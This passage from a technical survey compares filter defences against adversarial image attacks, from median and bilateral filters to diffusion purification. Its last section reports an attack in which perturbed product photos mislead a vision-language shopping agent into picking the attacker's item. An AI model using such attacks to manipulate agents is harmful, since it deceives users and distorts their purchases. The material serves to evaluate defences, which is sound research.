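This is probably because the trained network had learned cutoffs suited to changes of 0.3. By the margin rule, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 still protects black and white pixels against changes of 0.4, so the filter restores most of the digit before the network receives it.

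The attacker in this test ignored the filter and wasted much of the budget on those pixels. An attacker who knew about the filter would concentrate on the pixels that can flip, which are those with values between 0.1 and 0.9. An average digit probably has between 47 and 150 of them. The 94.21% result therefore shows that thresholding removes the perturbations that defeated the trained network, but not how well the combination would do against perturbations designed to defeat it.

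The gain may disappear under such an attack. Thermometer encoding also seemed to improve adversarial training, but under Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attack the combination was less accurate than adversarial training alone.

### A median filter in the 2017 competition

A 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS tested filters against attacks by rival teams. It received 107 defences and 156 attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by 4 to 16 grey levels, and the attackers didn't know which defences they would face.

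Yerkebulan Berdibekov's entry, which came fourth, placed a 2 × 2 median filter in front of four adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions. The final score is average accuracy over all the attacks, and the last column gives each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Defence | Rank | Score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to remove perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
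| Random resizing and padding, adversarially trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filter, four adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Organisers' baseline: one adversarially trained network | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Berdibekov's own tests isolate the filter's effect, which the comparison with the baseline doesn't, because Berdibekov also used more networks. The tests used a version of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack with changes of up to 16 grey levels, and measured how often the four networks together were wrong.

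| Networks used to compute the attack | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| The four defending networks | 100% | 39.4% |

The filter slightly weakened the defence against perturbations computed on other networks, but greatly strengthened it against those computed on the defending networks themselves. Perturbations fitted closely to particular networks may depend on details that a median filter disturbs, while those that transfer between networks are harder to disrupt. The filter probably did well in the competition because several leading teams computed their attacks on the same public networks that Berdibekov used.

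Some attackers in the competition prepared for filters without knowing the defences. Berdibekov notes that teams developed smoother perturbations, which fooled defences based on smoothing up to 50–60% of the time.

### Noise followed by a bilateral filter

Stalder and colleagues combined two weak defences that should fail in different circumstances. Their system adds random noise to the image and then applies a bilateral filter many times. The filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives little weight to those with very different intensities, so it smooths flat areas and keeps edges. The network trains on images processed the same way.

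An analysis of an idealised filter showed that smoothing fails when even a thin region of adversarial images extends close to the clean image. Adding noise works well against a thin region, because a random shift is likely to move the image out of it. Noise fails when the region is thick, because the shifted image is still inside it, but smoothing can still work if the thick region is far from the clean image. To defeat both defences, the adversarial region must be thick and close to the clean image.

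This argument assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which no real filter does. It also doesn't show what shape the regions have in a real network, so the experiments matter more. The table gives accuracy for the small CIFAR-10 network, trained without adversarial images. The L∞ budget was about 8 grey levels.

| Processing | Clean | L∞ attack | L∞ attack with EOT | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
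|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 43.0% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 47.2% |

Under the ordinary L∞ attack, the combination gained 36 points, more than the 26 that the two parts gained separately. Much of this gain came from the noise disrupting the attack, since accuracy fell from 36.5% to 18.9% when the attack averaged over the noise with EOT. That attack took 50 steps but averaged only two random draws at each, which is few for noise with a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels. A more thorough attack might lower accuracy further.

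Applying the filter 50 times instead of 10 at test time raised accuracy under the EOT attack to 30.8%. A fast form of adversarial training reached 40.3% on the same network without any filter.

Stalder and colleagues then added their processing to larger networks that did use adversarial training. They tested these with AutoAttack, at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8 grey levels.

| Network and defence | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
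|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, adversarial training | 90.1% | 64.4% | – |
| Medium, with noise and filter | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| Large, adversarial training | 93.0% | 71.4% | – |
| Large, with noise and filter | 90.1% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| Largest, adversarial training | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |

The large network with noise and filtering beat the previous record of 73.7% under standard AutoAttack but fell just below it when the attack averaged over the noise. It needed about 35% of the record holder's training computation. By Stalder and colleagues' formula, 100 passes of the filter take about 31 million operations per image, less than 0.1% of the 52 billion that the large network needs.

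The benefit shrinks as the network improves. Under AutoAttack with EOT, noise and filtering added 6.5 points to the medium network and 1.6 to the large one. The comparison for the large network isn't exact, because the version with filtering trained on a third as many synthetic images.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that leaves out the noise and targets the filter directly. This attack removed most of the defence's apparent extra strength against perturbations larger than those used in training. They suspect that the filter had been hiding the loss gradient. At the usual budget, the defence still added at least 5.5 points under every attack in these tests, which used the medium network and a smaller one.

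The remaining gain may be real, but even AutoAttack with EOT can miss most of the weaknesses of a random defence, as it did with random mixtures of filters. The gain also varies with the data. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 4 grey levels, adding filtering to noise raised the score of a network without adversarial training from 36.1% to 37.1% under the EOT attack.

In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues tested a filter modelled on the electrical links between light-sensitive cells in the eye. Each simulated cell receives one pixel, and its voltage moves towards those of its neighbours. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with this filter kept 44–68% accuracy under an oblivious PGD attack, compared with about 10% for rounding and JPEG. The protection disappeared when Yue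 and colleagues let the attack's gradient pass through the filter. They point out that the brain sends no such signal back to the retina, but an attacker can still compute the gradient.

### Filters and the strongest trained networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in its list for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. RobustBench excludes classifiers that behave randomly or whose gradients are usually zero, because standard attacks can make them look much more robust than they are. Thresholding doesn't qualify because its gradients are usually zero. Stalder and colleagues compare their results with the leaderboard's, but their defence doesn't qualify either because it adds random noise.

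Simple filters protect much less than the best defences. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with inputs rounded to four bits kept only 6.7% accuracy under an adaptive attack of 2 grey levels, whereas the best adversarially trained network in Stalder and colleagues' comparison kept 73.7% at 8 grey levels. A 2 × 2 median filter barely changed the size of the perturbation that He and colleagues needed to fool the network.

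The main drawback of adversarial training is how much computation it takes. Stalder and colleagues calculate that one training step on an image takes about 27 times as much computation as classifying it. Their large network took about 20 days to train on eight graphics processors.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Diffusion purification uses one as a filter by adding noise to an image and then removing the noise with the model. This resembles Stalder and colleagues' method, but uses a large trained network instead of the bilateral filter.

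If x is the image and z is random noise, the model starts from

√a · x + √(1 − a) · z

where a is between 0 and 1. A smaller a buries more of the perturbation in noise but also more of the image, and the model has to invent whatever it can't recover.

Early results overstated how well purification protects, partly because it is hard to attack properly. Removing the noise can take several hundred steps, and an attacker needs the loss gradient through all of them. *NADD* (2026) explains that the designers of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, used an efficient method that gave only approximate gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later evaluations that showed the gains were overestimated. In one of them, robust accuracy was 45.83%.

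Two attacks in *Keep It Real* (2025) illustrate the difficulty. The first used BPDA with a neural network standing in for the purifier. It left accuracy at 69%, about the same as random noise did, so the gradients were useless. The second ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images, which took two days on two high-end graphics processors, and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. Some of those errors may have come from the purifier's randomness, which sometimes causes mistakes on images the classifier would otherwise get right.

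Purifiers, like blurs and median filters, also have difficulty removing perturbations that vary slowly across the image. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 against a low-frequency attack called DiffBreak, and both had 0.0% accuracy. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than using one of the usual norms, so this result isn't directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

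### Filters in front of a vision-language model

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared simple filters with diffusion purifiers on a shopping agent. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, to choose a requested product from five on a web page. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 grey levels per pixel. The changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products.

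Some of the perturbations were designed to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur, since websites often process the pictures that sellers upload. Lin and colleagues compared defences at settings with similar losses of accuracy on clean pages. They measured accuracy under attack on 60 pages.

| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
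| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 3.0 points | 36.7% | – |
| Added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Without any defence, the perturbations built to survive processing made the agent choose the attacker's product on 62% of pages. The simple filters therefore helped little, if at all, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The purifiers did much better, but their figures against an aware attacker are upper bounds on their protection, because the adaptive attack used 60 steps and averaged only two random draws per step.

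The purifiers were also far slower. The faster version took about one second per pass on a high-end graphics processor and needed four passes for each page. An earlier version with 200 steps took 46 seconds per pass and was no more accurate.

Purification loses more accuracy or takes more time when images contain small text. When the agent answered questions about writing in photographs, shrinking each image to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model requires lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by only 4.0 points, but this relied on a vote over 20 passes, which took nearly half a minute per image.

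An attacker could also prepare for a filter without knowing its exact setting in tests on the same photographs. When perturbations were limited to 8 grey levels, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against those built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%.
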